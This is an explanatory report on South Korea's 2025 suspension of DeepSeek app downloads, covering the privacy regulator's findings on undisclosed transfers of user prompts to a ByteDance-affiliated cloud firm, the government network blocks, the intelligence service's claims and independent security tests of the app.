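# South Korea's 2025 suspension of DeepSeek downloads

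## What happened between January and April 2025

DeepSeek, a Chinese artificial intelligence company, withdrew its chatbot app from South Korean app stores on 15 February 2025 on the recommendation of the country's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC). It put the app back on 28 April, after changing how it handled Korean users' data. The suspension covered only new downloads, so people who already had the app could keep using it. Over the same period, a number of ministries and other public bodies separately blocked their staff from accessing DeepSeek on work devices, on security grounds.

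### DeepSeek and the ways to use it

DeepSeek, founded in Hangzhou in 2023, became famous in January 2025 with R1, a "reasoning" model, which works through intermediate steps before giving an answer. The company claimed that R1 matched OpenAI's best models at a fraction of the cost. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026), a survey of how regulators around the world reacted, reports that the app overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US store. It also reports that the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $589 billion in market value on 27 January, as investors began to doubt that leading AI required so many expensive chips. In South Korea, about 1.2 million people used DeepSeek on their smartphones in the fourth week of January, making it second to ChatGPT, according to a Wiseapp Retail analysis cited in the Associated Press article *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps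 due to privacy concerns* (2025).

A person can use a DeepSeek model through the phone app, through the website, or by running a copy of the model. The app and the website both send the user's prompt (the text a person gives a chatbot) over the internet to DeepSeek's computers, which send back an answer. The prompt leaves South Korea, since DeepSeek says it keeps user data on "secure servers located in the People's Republic of China" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

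DeepSeek publishes R1 with open weights, which means anyone can download the files that make up the trained model and run them on their own computer. Prompts typed into such a copy go to whoever operates that computer, not to DeepSeek. The full model is far too large for an ordinary PC, but DeepSeek also released smaller versions that a good laptop can run. The suspension affected only new downloads of the app.

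### The regulator and the law

The PIPC enforces the Personal Information Protection Act (PIPA), South Korea's general privacy law. PIPA requires companies to get a user's explicit consent before providing personal data to a third party, and it permits overseas transfers (sending personal data to a recipient in another country) only on stated legal grounds. Companies must also publish a privacy policy with required details, including how they destroy data and how to reach their privacy officer. The law distinguishes between giving data to another firm for that firm's own purposes and hiring a contractor to process it, which Korean officials call "consignment". Companies must tell users about both. This distinction mattered later because the recipient in the DeepSeek case turned out to be a cloud provider.

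The PIPC can open a preliminary inspection, a step short of a formal investigation, in which it reviews a service for privacy risks and then recommends changes. Its 2024 inspection of six AI services, including those of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, took about five months. An inspection can lead to a corrective recommendation, which is a request to fix a breach of the law. The company can refuse, but if it accepts, the recommendation has the force of a binding order.

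### From the launch to the suspension

DeepSeek launched its service in South Korea on 15 January 2025 with no office or representative in the country, so the PIPC had nobody local to question. On 31 January it sent an inquiry to the company's headquarters in China, by email according to Christakis and Raj. According to The Asia Business Daily's *PIPC Raises Security Concerns Over DeepSeek... Official Inquiry Sent to Chinese Headquarters*, the PIPC asked who was responsible for the data, what the company collected and why, how it used and stored the data, and whether it shared them with anyone. The PIPC also tried to reach DeepSeek through a Korean-Chinese data protection centre that the Korea Internet & Security Agency runs in Beijing, and planned to use diplomatic channels as well.

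Before receiving answers to its inquiry, the PIPC worked with specialist institutions to install the service and analyse the traffic it sent during use. PIPC staff also read the privacy policy and terms of use. At a briefing on 7 February, officials said that they had not confirmed any specific danger, so this was not yet an official investigation, and that they could not name measures they might take. A reply to such an inquiry usually took about two working weeks, followed by several more rounds of questions.

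On 10 February DeepSeek appointed a domestic agent, the Korean law firm Bae, Kim & Lee. It then told the PIPC that it had been somewhat neglectful of Korean privacy law when it launched its service worldwide, and promised to cooperate. The PIPC's announcement, as The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek App New Downloads Suspended* (2025) reproduces it, dates the appointment but not the admission, which probably came in the five days between the appointment and the suspension. The admission is also vaguer than some headlines suggest, since DeepSeek did not concede any particular breach in the passages that the PIPC made public.

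The PIPC advised against keeping the app in stores while DeepSeek made its corrections, saying that bringing the service into line with PIPA would inevitably take considerable time and that it wanted to stop concerns from spreading in the meantime. The app had gained over a million Korean users within about two weeks of its launch. It would have gained many more during an inspection of several months, all on terms that the regulator already considered deficient. But the concerns were about public feeling as much as about data. By mid-February, ministries, police and large companies had already barred DeepSeek from their devices or networks, and the PIPC was under some pressure to be seen doing something.

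The PIPC recommended a suspension instead of imposing a ban. The Korea Daily's *Korea suspends DeepSeek app downloads over user data transfer to ByteDance* (2025) quotes its explanation: "A full-scale ban could be controversial before its liability is officially determined." The inspection had hardly begun, so the PIPC had no finding to support an order. A recommendation didn't need one and could take effect as soon as DeepSeek agreed.

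DeepSeek agreed, and at 6 p.m. on Saturday 15 February the app disappeared from the Korean versions of Apple's App Store and Google Play. The PIPC announced this at a briefing on Monday 17 February.

### How voluntary it was

In February, the PIPC recommended that DeepSeek suspend downloads, and DeepSeek withdrew the app itself. The PIPC issued no order to DeepSeek or the app stores, but much of the coverage reported a ban or an order. DW's *DeepSeek* (2025) reported in its headline that South Korea had temporarily banned the app, and 9to5Mac reported that the regulator had ordered companies like Apple and Google to block downloads. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission adopted an order temporarily banning DeepSeek* (2025), an entry in a database of policy decisions, has the same error in its title. That error matters more because researchers rely on such databases.

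ByteDance, the Beijing company that owns TikTok, was involved only as the recipient of data from DeepSeek's app. The Korea Daily wrongly reported that ByteDance had suspended the downloads and admitted neglecting Korean law.

"Voluntary" needs some qualification, however. DeepSeek had just admitted to neglecting the law that the PIPC enforces, and a company in that position can expect a less friendly procedure if it rejects the regulator's advice. Christakis and Raj attribute DeepSeek's cooperation partly to the PIPC's record of tough enforcement, which made the consequences of refusal credible. That seems right, although DeepSeek has not publicly explained its reasons and the size of the Korean market may have mattered as much.

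The PIPC also said it knew of no other country where DeepSeek had voluntarily suspended its service, and contrasted the case with Italy, where the authorities had stepped in. This contrast is slightly overstated, because DeepSeek told the Italian regulator on 29 January, the day before the regulator imposed its ban, that it had already removed its app from the Italian stores. The South Korean case was new because DeepSeek withdrew the app as part of an agreed plan to correct the service and return.

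### What the PIPC knew on 17 February

At the briefing, Nam Seok, director of the PIPC's investigation bureau, said the commission had confirmed that DeepSeek user information was transferred to ByteDance. He also said that DeepSeek had not given users the notices PIPA requires about third parties and contractors, and that it appeared to collect too much personal information. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek App 'New Downloads' Suspended... Excessive Personal Data Collection Confirmed* notes that he did not specify what information had gone to ByteDance.

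A day later, a PIPC official said in The Korea Times' *DeepSeek sent Korean user data to China's ByteDance* (2025), "We confirmed DeepSeek communicating with ByteDance," but added that the commission had "yet to confirm what data was transferred and to what extent". The commission also could not explain the purpose of the connection. This is roughly what one would expect from a first round of traffic analysis, which readily shows which servers an app contacts. Working out what the app sends them can take much longer, particularly if the traffic is encrypted.

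In February, the PIPC established only that data was going to ByteDance without proper disclosure in the privacy policy. It left open whether the data was technical details about the phone or people's conversations with the chatbot, and whether ByteDance was receiving it for its own use or as a hired contractor. Some later accounts overstate this finding. Christakis and Raj write that the PIPC discovered within days of its inquiry that DeepSeek had passed on users' prompts, but the commission's February statements do not support this. It announced the finding about prompts on 24 April, after a two-month inspection.

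### What the suspension left open

Anyone in South Korea who had installed the app before the evening of 15 February could keep using it, and the website stayed open to everyone. People whose app-store accounts were registered abroad could still download the app. Anyone with a suitable computer could also download the open weights, which DeepSeek and the PIPC never discussed.

Asked about people who already had the app, Nam said that the company could take no appropriate measure and that the nature of the internet made blocking difficult. This is only partly convincing, because the app does not work without DeepSeek's servers, and DeepSeek could have refused connections from South Korean addresses, at least for users who did not disguise their location. But that would have cut off more than a million people based on an unfinished inquiry, and it would have closely resembled the full ban that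 the PIPC had decided against.

Choi Jang-hyuk, the PIPC's vice chairman, urged existing users to keep personal information out of their prompts until the final results came out, and Nam suggested that they could delete the app if they were worried. The PIPC also promised to examine what DeepSeek had done with the data they had already entered, and to take measures if necessary.

The suspension gave a fair amount of protection to people who might otherwise have installed the app, provided they did not use the website instead. For existing users, it changed very little at first. DeepSeek did not stop sending prompts to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a ByteDance-affiliated cloud company, until 10 April, nearly eight weeks after the app had left the stores, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025).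 The inspection ended the practice, while the suspension only limited how many people it affected in the meantime.

### The results and the return

The PIPC had spent five months examining the six earlier services. It expected to need less time for DeepSeek because it had only one company to examine and could draw on its experience from 2024, and the review took a little over two months. The commissioners approved the results at a plenary meeting on 23 April and published them the next day. They found that DeepSeek had transferred Korean users' data to four companies in China and the United States without notifying the users or getting their consent, and that the data sent to Volcano Engine included the full text of prompts. The PIPC issued a corrective recommendation and gave DeepSeek ten days to accept it.

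The regulator did not set a date for the app's return. Nam said at the 24 April briefing that if DeepSeek accepted and carried out the recommendations, "it will be able to independently decide to resume app downloads", The Asia Business Daily reported. This is perhaps the clearest evidence that there was no ban, since a banned company has to wait for someone to lift the ban.

DeepSeek formally notified the PIPC that it accepted the corrective recommendation, though the Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* called the acceptance only partial. It also published a revised privacy policy with a Korean version. On Monday 28 April, four days after the recommendation, DeepSeek made the app available again, ending a withdrawal of 72 days. The company itself had decided throughout whether South Koreans could download the app, and Lee (2025), in *DeepSeek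 resumes services in South Korea after privacy compliance*, described the end of a "self-imposed suspension". DeepSeek's acceptance turned the recommendation into a binding order on its treatment of personal data, with a progress report due within 60 days.

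## The privacy regulator's case for correcting the app and letting it return

The PIPC objected to how DeepSeek sent data abroad, not to the transfers themselves. At the 24 April briefing, Nam Seok pointed out that ChatGPT and other AI services also send data abroad, but DeepSeek, as Korea JoongAng Daily quotes him, "failed to inform users or obtain permission". On this view, a foreign AI service may operate in South Korea as long as it obeys PIPA. If it breaks the law, the regulator should find the breach, get the company to correct it, and check that it has.

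Ko Hak-soo, the PIPC's chair, made the same case on 27 March, while the inspection was still under way. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek intends to comply with domestic laws* (2025), he told reporters that DeepSeek considered the Korean market important and had promised to try to comply. He added that using open-source AI models, which include DeepSeek's, was "something to be encouraged", provided that the authorities watched for security problems. He also said that both sides would have to agree that the preparations were sufficient before downloads resumed. This is slightly at odds with Nam's later statement that DeepSeek could decide on its own. The decision was formally DeepSeek's, but the company was unlikely to bring the app back while the regulator was still telling it what to fix.

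The PIPC also issued a compliance checklist for foreign companies to use before they launch in South Korea, according to GRC Report's *PIPC Calls for Changes to DeepSeek’s Privacy Practices* (2025). The checklist suggests that the regulator did not want to keep such services out.

### The findings of 24 April

The PIPC's broadest finding was that DeepSeek had transferred data to four other companies, three in China and one in the United States, without disclosing it. Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) dates the transfers to between 15 January and 15 February. The PIPC said their purposes included improving the service and keeping it secure. DeepSeek gave the PIPC documents on the transfers during the inspection and named the four recipients in the revised policy it published on 28 April.

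The PIPC estimated that these transfers may have affected around 1.5 million people. Radio Free Asia links the estimate to a figure of about 50,000 daily users over one month, and 50,000 multiplied by 30 is 1.5 million. But this calculation counts a person who used DeepSeek on ten days as ten people. If the PIPC calculated it that way, the real number would be well below 1.5 million unless hardly anyone used the app on more than one day. However, Wiseapp Retail estimated that DeepSeek had 1.2 million smartphone users in a single week of January, while 50,000 users a day allows for at most 350,000 different people in a week. At least one of these figures is badly wrong. It seems safest to treat 1.5 million as an upper estimate.

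The most serious finding was that DeepSeek sent users' prompts to Volcano Engine, along with information about their devices, networks and apps. DeepSeek said it used Volcano Engine's cloud services to fix security weaknesses and improve the interface. The PIPC replied that this did not require the content of prompts. That seems right, because an engineer who wants to know why a screen loads slowly needs the phone model and the app version, but not what the user asked.

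Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Sanctioned by PIPC for Unauthorized Overseas Transfer of Data* gives 10 March as the date DeepSeek began blocking further transfers of prompts, which is probably a slip for 10 April. Korea JoongAng Daily, Radio Free Asia and the Reuters text in The News International's *South Korea raises alarm citing user information transfer by DeepSeek* all give April.

DeepSeek also told the PIPC that Volcano Engine, though affiliated with ByteDance, was a separate legal entity with no part in ByteDance's operations. The PIPC's statement, quoted by Radio Free Asia, attributes this claim to DeepSeek, though some reports have presented it as the PIPC's own finding. According to the statement, DeepSeek also said the data would be used only to run and improve the service, not for marketing. Separate legal status does little to show that Volcano Engine is independent of ByteDance,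 since a subsidiary is normally a separate legal entity that its parent can still control.

DeepSeek used people's prompts to develop and train its models, as many AI companies do. Its main competitors let users refuse, but DeepSeek did not, and its terms and privacy policy did not explain the practice properly. It added an opt-out on 17 March, after the PIPC raised the matter. It also agreed to follow protective measures that the Korean authorities had recommended to large AI providers in 2024. These include removing web pages that expose details such as resident registration numbers or bank accounts, and telling users clearly how their data is used in training.

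The privacy policy was available only in Chinese and English when the service launched. It left out required details on safety measures, the privacy officer and data destruction. It also listed users' typing patterns among the data collected, though DeepSeek said it had never collected them. On 28 March the company submitted a Korean version with the missing items.

DeepSeek said that it did not collect data from children under 14, but it had no way of knowing because it did not check users' ages at registration. It introduced an age check during the inspection. The PIPC also advised DeepSeek to find and delete any data from children who had already registered.

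Korea JoongAng Daily reports that DeepSeek had fixed several security flaws that foreign media had criticised. The PIPC still recommended better protection across all systems that handle personal data, so it evidently did not think these fixes were enough.

These dates are fairly good evidence that the PIPC's cooperative approach worked. DeepSeek made most of the changes within about two months, before the PIPC issued any formal recommendation. The order of the changes supports the approach less well. The PIPC had known since February that data was going to ByteDance's cloud, but DeepSeek added the opt-out and rewrote the policy before it stopped sending prompts there. Existing users might reasonably have wanted the transfers stopped first.

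### What the law required, and what DeepSeek agreed to

Article 28-8 of PIPA allows a company to transfer personal data overseas if the user separately consents. It also allows transfers based on a statute or treaty, a certification that the PIPC recognises, or a PIPC decision that the destination protects data about as well as South Korea does. Finally, a company may have a foreign contractor process or store data without separate consent if it needs this to perform its contract with the user, and if it discloses the arrangement in its privacy policy or tells the user directly. *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, summarises the general rule as detailed notice and consent "or equivalent safeguards".

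The contractor ground helps explain why so much of the case depended on disclosure. An AI company may need to rent computers or buy security services from other firms, and it could well do so lawfully without each user's consent. But DeepSeek had disclosed nothing, so it could not rely on this ground, and it did not have users' consent either.

This legal ground covers only transfers that are necessary for the contract with the user, and the PIPC had concluded that Volcano Engine did not need the prompts. A better privacy policy could therefore make the other transfers lawful, but probably not the transfer of prompts. That may be why the PIPC asked DeepSeek to destroy the prompts rather than only disclose where they had gone.

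The PIPC issued two kinds of recommendation. As Asia Business Daily explains, it uses corrective recommendations for clear violations of the law, and improvement recommendations where a violation is unclear but the company should still do better. DeepSeek received three corrective recommendations:

- establish a legal basis for overseas transfers
- immediately destroy the prompts that had gone to Volcano Engine
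- publish the privacy policy in Korean

The four improvement recommendations were advisory:

- follow the 2024 protective measures for AI services
- check for children's data and destroy it
- strengthen security across its systems
- appoint a domestic representative

The PIPC did not treat everything it criticised as a clear breach. Its corrective recommendations did not cover the missing opt-out or age check, either because the law was unclear on them or because DeepSeek had already fixed them.

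According to *DeepSeek's data practices trigger regulatory action in South Korea* (Lee, 2025), the PIPC might have opened a formal investigation or taken other measures if DeepSeek had refused the corrective recommendations. Refusal would therefore not have brought an automatic penalty.

DeepSeek's acceptance made the corrective recommendations binding, under what Christakis and Raj identify as Article 63-2 of PIPA. Headlines saying DeepSeek had been "ordered" to change its practices were therefore premature on 24 April but roughly correct four days later, at least for the three corrective items. Christakis and Raj also count stronger security and a local presence among the binding items, but the Asia Business Daily account, which is more detailed on this point, lists both as improvement recommendations. The 60-day report had to cover both kinds of recommendation, and it would have been due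 around the end of June if the period began when DeepSeek accepted. The PIPC also planned at least two checks of its own.

The PIPC requested a domestic representative even though DeepSeek had already appointed a Korean law firm, whose role seems to have been limited. Benzinga, a financial news service, describes the firm in Korean as a legal representative, meaning a lawyer who acts for a client. Ko said that DeepSeek appointed it after receiving the PIPC's inquiry, in order to communicate with the commission. PIPA also provides for a standing domestic agent, who handles users' complaints and supplies documents to the regulator on behalf of a foreign company, and the PIPC most likely still wanted DeepSeek to appoint one. Nam said the commission would use the representative to monitor compliance more closely. Because the request was advisory, the PIPC evidently did not consider the absence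 of such an agent a clear violation.

### One user's prompt on three dates

Suppose a woman in Daejeon installed the app in January and asks it to help her write to her employer about a diagnosis of depression.

If a user includes a diagnosis in her prompt on 5 February, her text goes to DeepSeek's servers in China. DeepSeek also sends all of the text to Volcano Engine, along with information about her phone, network and app, and may use the text to train its models. If she reads English or Chinese, she can learn from the privacy policy that DeepSeek stores her data in China, but she has no way to learn that Volcano Engine receives it. The app has no setting to refuse the transfer or the training, so her only real protection is to leave the diagnosis out.

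DeepSeek (2025) published the next version of the policy on 14 February, the day before the suspension, but it would not have helped her much. It mentions "service providers" without naming them, and has supplementary terms for Europe but none for South Korea. People who object to DeepSeek's use of their data may send "feedback" to an email address.

By 12 April, DeepSeek has stopped sending the text of her letter to Volcano Engine. It may still send the technical information, since the block covered the content of prompts and the policy of 28 April still listed four foreign recipients. She can also opt out of having her letter used for training, an option available since 17 March. The public policy does not yet reflect these changes. DeepSeek has given the PIPC a Korean version but is waiting until the relaunch to publish it, so for a few weeks she has somewhat better protection than the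 published documents describe.

As of 30 April, South Korean users could read DeepSeek's privacy policy in Korean. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Publishes Korean Privacy Policy... App Downloads Yet to Resume* describes a separate annex for South Korea, which promises to process data in compliance with the Personal Information Protection Act (PIPA) and lists three data recipients in China and one in the United States. Users can refuse these transfers by email, but this is more trouble than changing a setting, and most people will probably never do it. According to the newspaper, the opt-out also lets users have what they typed deleted.

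Her letter still goes to China on all three dates. The right to refuse transfers applies to the other companies that receive her data from DeepSeek, but her letter must still reach DeepSeek's own servers for the app to answer it. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek, Partial Change in Privacy Policy... Chinese Data Storage Remains Unchanged* made the same point about the February revision. The PIPC did not ask DeepSeek to store Korean data elsewhere in any of its seven recommendations. Storage in China was still part of the service at the end of the year. Christakis and Raj note that the policy last updated on 22 December 2025 explicitly discloses it to European users.

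This follows from the PIPC's view of the problem. PIPA requires a company to have a legal ground for sending data abroad and to tell its users, and a company can do both while keeping all the data in China. The woman in Daejeon now has the information to decide whether she minds this, but if she does, the corrected app is no more useful to her than the old one.

### Whether Volcano Engine deleted the old prompts

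The letter from 5 February is a separate problem, because stopping new transfers did not affect the prompts that Volcano Engine already had. The PIPC had recommended that these be destroyed immediately. On 28 April, the day the app returned, a commission official told The Asia Business Daily that the PIPC could confirm their destruction only after receiving the relevant materials, "so it has not yet been verified". This may be why the newspaper described DeepSeek's acceptance as partial, although DeepSeek had formally accepted the whole corrective recommendation.

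Deletion is much harder to check than the other remedies. Anyone can read the privacy policy or look for the opt-out, and the PIPC can test whether the app still contacts Volcano Engine by analysing its traffic, as it did in February. But the PIPC cannot see what remains on a cloud company's disks in Beijing, including backups, so it has to rely largely on documents from DeepSeek, which in turn has to rely on Volcano Engine. Nam said that the PIPC would work with privacy regulators abroad to protect data that had already left the country. The PIPC also lists a meeting with the Chinese government on 28 May 2025, at which it called for "safe management of personal data". DeepSeek is not named in the announcement's title, but it may well have come up.

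On 27 November 2025, the PIPC presented its handling of DeepSeek in the final round of a competition for the best examples of "proactive administration". Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* marks the matter as "concluded" from that date, and its title refers to "corrective implementation". This suggests that the PIPC was satisfied with what DeepSeek had done, but it is weak evidence that DeepSeek deleted the prompts. An agency competing for a prize has an incentive to present its work as a success, and "corrective implementation" could refer to the Korean privacy policy as easily as to the deletion. Two months later, Christakis and Raj still described the follow-up inspections as planned and reported no results.

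There appears to be no public confirmation that Volcano Engine destroyed the prompts. The PIPC may have received satisfactory proof in DeepSeek's 60-day report or during its own checks and not published it. But the deletion was the only binding remedy that users could not check for themselves, so a sentence from the PIPC on how it had verified the deletion would have been very useful.

Even a confirmed deletion would have removed only Volcano Engine's copies. DeepSeek kept its own copies, and for the two months before the opt-out became available, Korean users could not keep their prompts out of its training data. The regulator did not recommend that DeepSeek retrain or withdraw any model trained on those prompts.

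## The security case for blocking DeepSeek in government and companies

Many public bodies objected mainly to the app sending South Koreans' data to China, which the corrected version still did. Most of the official blocks date from the first week of February 2025, before the suspension and more than two months before the PIPC published its findings.

### The official blocks

Two notices preceded the blocks. On 3 February, South Korea's National Intelligence Service (NIS) wrote to ministries urging security precautions when staff used generative AI such as DeepSeek for official work, according to The Asia Business Daily's *NIS*. The next day, the Ministry of the Interior and Safety sent guidelines on generative AI to ministries and 17 metropolitan local governments. The Korea Times' *Gov't ministries block access to DeepSeek due to security concerns* (2025) reports that the guidelines did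 not name DeepSeek, though many people read them as aimed at it. Officials cited in Reuters' *South Korean ministries block DeepSeek on security concerns, officials say* (2025) said the government's notice covered AI services "including DeepSeek and ChatGPT". Both notices urged caution and left each body to decide whether to block any services.

Several did so within two days. *Korean foreign, trade ministries block access to DeepSeek* (Yonhap, in The Korea Times, 2025) and *South Korea ministries, police block DeepSeek access on security concerns* (AFP, in Gulf Today, 2025) describe which computers some of the blocks covered.

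| Body | Date in February 2025 | What it blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, the state-run nuclear operator | By the 5th | AI services, including DeepSeek |
| Foreign ministry | 5th | DeepSeek on computers with access to external networks |
| Defence ministry | 5th | DeepSeek on internet-connected PCs for military work |
| Trade ministry | 5th | DeepSeek on all its PCs, temporarily |
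| Science ministry | 6th | Access to DeepSeek |
| Environment ministry | 6th | Access to DeepSeek, as a "harmful website" |
| National Police Agency | 6th, from 7 a.m. | The DeepSeek domain on official computers |

The gender equality ministry also decided to limit use of DeepSeek, and the education ministry sent universities an advisory, according to *S. Korea* (Seong, Gu and colleagues, 2025). On 6 February, the finance and unification ministries were preparing to block it. Some municipal offices also blocked it, according to *South Korean intel agency warns against DeepSeek privacy risks* (Kim, 2025).

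The presidential office did not need to block DeepSeek because, it said, its staff had never been able to access external programs. The National Assembly, which has an internal and an external network, left DeepSeek accessible on the external one.

The blocks applied only to work computers. An official could still open DeepSeek on her own phone and type in something from the office. This is a fairly large gap, although a ministry has little power over what its staff do on their own devices.

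Some companies took similar steps. Kakao, which runs South Korea's main chat app, told employees to refrain from using DeepSeek because of security fears, Reuters reported. Kakao had announced a partnership with OpenAI the day before, so it also had a commercial reason to prefer another chatbot. Two other companies had broader rules covering generative AI in general. The chipmaker SK Hynix allowed only limited use when necessary, and the web company Naver asked employees not to use services that store data outside the company.

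### Why a small risk could justify a block

Suppose a trade official preparing for tariff talks pastes a draft summary of her ministry's position into DeepSeek. The text goes to servers in China. If a Chinese intelligence agency asks DeepSeek for it, the company would find it hard to refuse. South Korea would probably never learn of the request, and it could not get the document back.

The legal part of this argument usually rests on Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law. Jang, a researcher at the Korea Internet & Security Agency, quotes it as requiring all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with the state's intelligence work. Jang's Korean-language article on generative AI and privacy, *생성형 AI의 위협과 개인정보 자기통제권 보호 방안*, cites the concern that DeepSeek users' information could therefore reach the Chinese government at any time. The NIS warned more generally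 that Chinese law would allow the government to obtain the data on request.

Article 7 creates a broad duty to cooperate, so a ministry could worry about a future request for Korean data even without proof that anyone had already made one. The article itself is not such proof, and the NIS did not claim that anyone had asked DeepSeek for Korean data.

China's foreign ministry replied on 6 February that Beijing would never ask a company or individual to collect or store data in breach of the law. It also objected to turning trade and technology into questions of national security (Yim, *DeepSeek 'excessively' collects personal data*). The first statement does not really address South Korea's concern about what Chinese law permits, because a request under Article 7 would be lawful in China.

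The strongest argument for the blocks is that they cause little disruption. Officials had other chatbots, and a ministry that changes its mind can restore access in an afternoon, but it cannot undo the leak of a negotiating position or troop movement. Even a small chance that Chinese authorities would request user data therefore seems enough to justify a block on a defence ministry's computers.

A network block only protects a ministry against officials who break the rules by pasting confidential material into an outside chatbot, but those are the officials it has to worry about. The notices of 3 and 4 February relied on every employee being careful, whereas a block also works when someone is in a hurry.

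Ordinary questions can also be revealing when combined with data about the user's device and network. NowSecure (2025), an American company that tests mobile apps, imagines two people asking DeepSeek which elements are commonly used as nanoparticles. One looks like a student. The other is using the latest iPad on FirstNet, a US network for emergency services, and might interest a foreign intelligence service. NowSecure admits that the example is contrived, but it shows why a rule against typing in secrets may be too narrow for a ministry whose staff could be intelligence targets.

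Article 7 applies to every Chinese organisation, so this argument would also support blocking government computers from using any Chinese online service that stores users' text. The argument gives little reason to think that DeepSeek behaved worse than another Chinese company would have. Evidence for that would have to come from the technical claims about the app.

### The NIS statement of 9 February

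The NIS published a statement on Sunday 9 February, after what it called a technical verification of DeepSeek. The Asia Business Daily's *Kimchi Origin* gives the fullest account. The NIS claimed that:

- DeepSeek collected keyboard input patterns that could identify a person
- the app communicated with Chinese companies' servers, so that chat records could be transferred to them
- users had no way to keep their input out of the training data
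- DeepSeek shared information on how people used the service with advertisers, without conditions or a stated time limit
- it stored Korean users' data in China, where the government could request it

Later evidence supports some of these claims much better than others. DeepSeek's terms disclosed the storage in China, and the PIPC's findings supported the claims about training and chat records. On 9 February the NIS had said only that chat records could be transferred, so that warning was, if anything, too mild. The server the NIS named as an example, volceapplog.com, appears to belong to Volcano Engine.

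The advertising claim is weaker. *DeepSeek App* (Antil, 2025) reports that Privado, a privacy software company that Antil runs, recorded what the Android app sent during ordinary use and found no advertising data. The app did contain a ByteDance component that developers can use for marketing or usage analysis. The NIS may have based its claim on DeepSeek's privacy policy, which was broad enough to allow the sharing of advertising data.

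The NIS also asked DeepSeek about three sensitive subjects in different languages. In Korean, DeepSeek called kimchi a food imbued with Korean culture and history, but in Chinese it said kimchi came from China, not Korea. It described the Dano festival as Korean when asked in Korean, but as Chinese when asked in English or Chinese. The third question was about the legitimacy of the Northeast Project, a Chinese research programme that treated ancient kingdoms Koreans regard as their own as part of China's history. In Korean, DeepSeek mentioned differing views, but in English and Chinese it called the project a legitimate initiative to revitalise the region.

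The NIS said that ChatGPT and Naver's chatbot gave the same answers whatever the language. Yim reports that Reuters repeated the kimchi test on DeepSeek and got the same result as the NIS.

These tests are weaker evidence than they appear, because the questions do not have exact equivalents in Chinese. The Chinese name for Dano is also the name of China's Dragon Boat Festival, which falls on the same day, so "a traditional Chinese festival" is a reasonable answer to the question in Chinese. The answer about revitalising the northeast seems to refer to a separate Chinese economic programme for the region. Kimchi is the strongest of the three examples because DeepSeek explicitly denied that the dish was Korean, although the usual Chinese word for it also covers Chinese pickled vegetables.

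Slanted answers are a different problem from leaked documents. They would matter to a diplomat who asked DeepSeek for a briefing on a historical dispute, but they don't make a police computer less safe.

### Whether DeepSeek recorded keystrokes

The keystroke claim was the most alarming part of the NIS statement. Asia Business Daily noted in February that a person's typing rhythm can help identify them and might help someone infer a password.

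DeepSeek removed keystroke patterns from its privacy policy on 14 February, five days after the NIS statement. It later told the PIPC that it had not collected them in any country and had listed them while preparing the service, before it had decided what to collect, according to Asia Business Daily.

Privado tested the version of the Android app available on 27 January, when the policy still contained the keystroke clause, and found no keystroke data in the traffic, which supports DeepSeek on this point. Antil concluded that the policy described more data collection than the app carried out. NowSecure examined the iPhone app and was far more critical of DeepSeek, but its list of key risks does not include keystroke recording.

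So the NIS was probably wrong about this, perhaps because it assumed the policy was accurate. The NIS said it had confirmed the function, but news reports of its statement cite no recorded traffic or code that would show it.

However, Privado's tests are not conclusive. Privado found that prompts went only to DeepSeek's servers, while ByteDance's cloud received device identifiers and technical details. But Korean users' prompts were also going to Volcano Engine at the time. The app may have behaved differently in California, where Privado ran its tests, or the tests may have missed the transfer. If they missed prompts, they could also have missed typing patterns. In its published account, the PIPC attributes the denial to DeepSeek but doesn't say it checked the claim.

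Jang's article still lists keystroke patterns among the data DeepSeek collects. It cites the policy of 14 February, but Asia Business Daily says that version removed the reference to keystroke patterns.

The dispute over keystroke collection matters less to the official blocks than its prominence suggests, because a ministry worried about what its staff type into a chatbot would worry whether or not the chatbot also records how they type. The dispute matters more to comparisons between DeepSeek and other services. An environment ministry official justified the ministry's block by saying that DeepSeek was understood to collect data differently from ChatGPT, and the NIS presented keystroke collection as one of the main differences.

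### What outside researchers observed

In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open. According to Christakis, in *DeepSeek and the China data question*, it held more than a million lines of chat histories and API secrets, the codes programs use to access a service. DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz reported it.

The exposed DeepSeek database that Wiz discovered is probably the best technical evidence for the blocks. It contained actual conversations, and the evidence doesn't depend on any assumption about the Chinese government. A confidential draft in that database would have been open to criminals and to every intelligence service, including North Korea's. The discovery doesn't establish that anyone else took the data, but a ministry could reasonably doubt DeepSeek's ability to protect what it stored.

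NowSecure published its analysis of the iPhone app on 6 February. It ran the app on real devices and found that DeepSeek had switched off an Apple protection that stops apps from sending sensitive data over unencrypted connections. When a user first opened the app, it sent some registration and device data without encryption. Anyone with access to a network carrying the traffic could read or alter that data (Krebs on Security, 2025).

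In NowSecure's technical details, the addresses for DeepSeek's chat functions all use encrypted connections. The two unencrypted addresses listed belong to a service that builds profiles of devices. NowSecure's summary is less clear and could leave the impression that conversations also travelled unencrypted.

NowSecure also found careless mistakes in how the app protected data on the phone, though these don't amount to spying. The app encrypted some stored data with 3DES, an outdated method, using a key written into its code. Every copy of the app contains the same code, so anyone who extracts such a key from one copy can use it on data from another. NowSecure also recovered a username, password and encryption keys from a file on the device, which an attacker could do mainly with physical access to an unlocked phone.

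Both NowSecure and Privado saw the app send device information to ByteDance's cloud. NowSecure found that one of the destination addresses belonged to a server in the United States, on an American telecommunications company's network. It noted that a company may use a local server for speed, or to hide where the data will end up. The tests show that ByteDance's cloud service received the information, but not where ByteDance stored it afterwards or who read it.

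NowSecure and Privado both sell app-testing products, which gives them a reason to publish alarming results. This is a greater concern with NowSecure, which urged organisations to remove the app at once and invited them to contact it about their other apps. Privado's conclusion that DeepSeek collected less than its policy allowed is somewhat more credible because a company selling privacy software has less reason to publish it.

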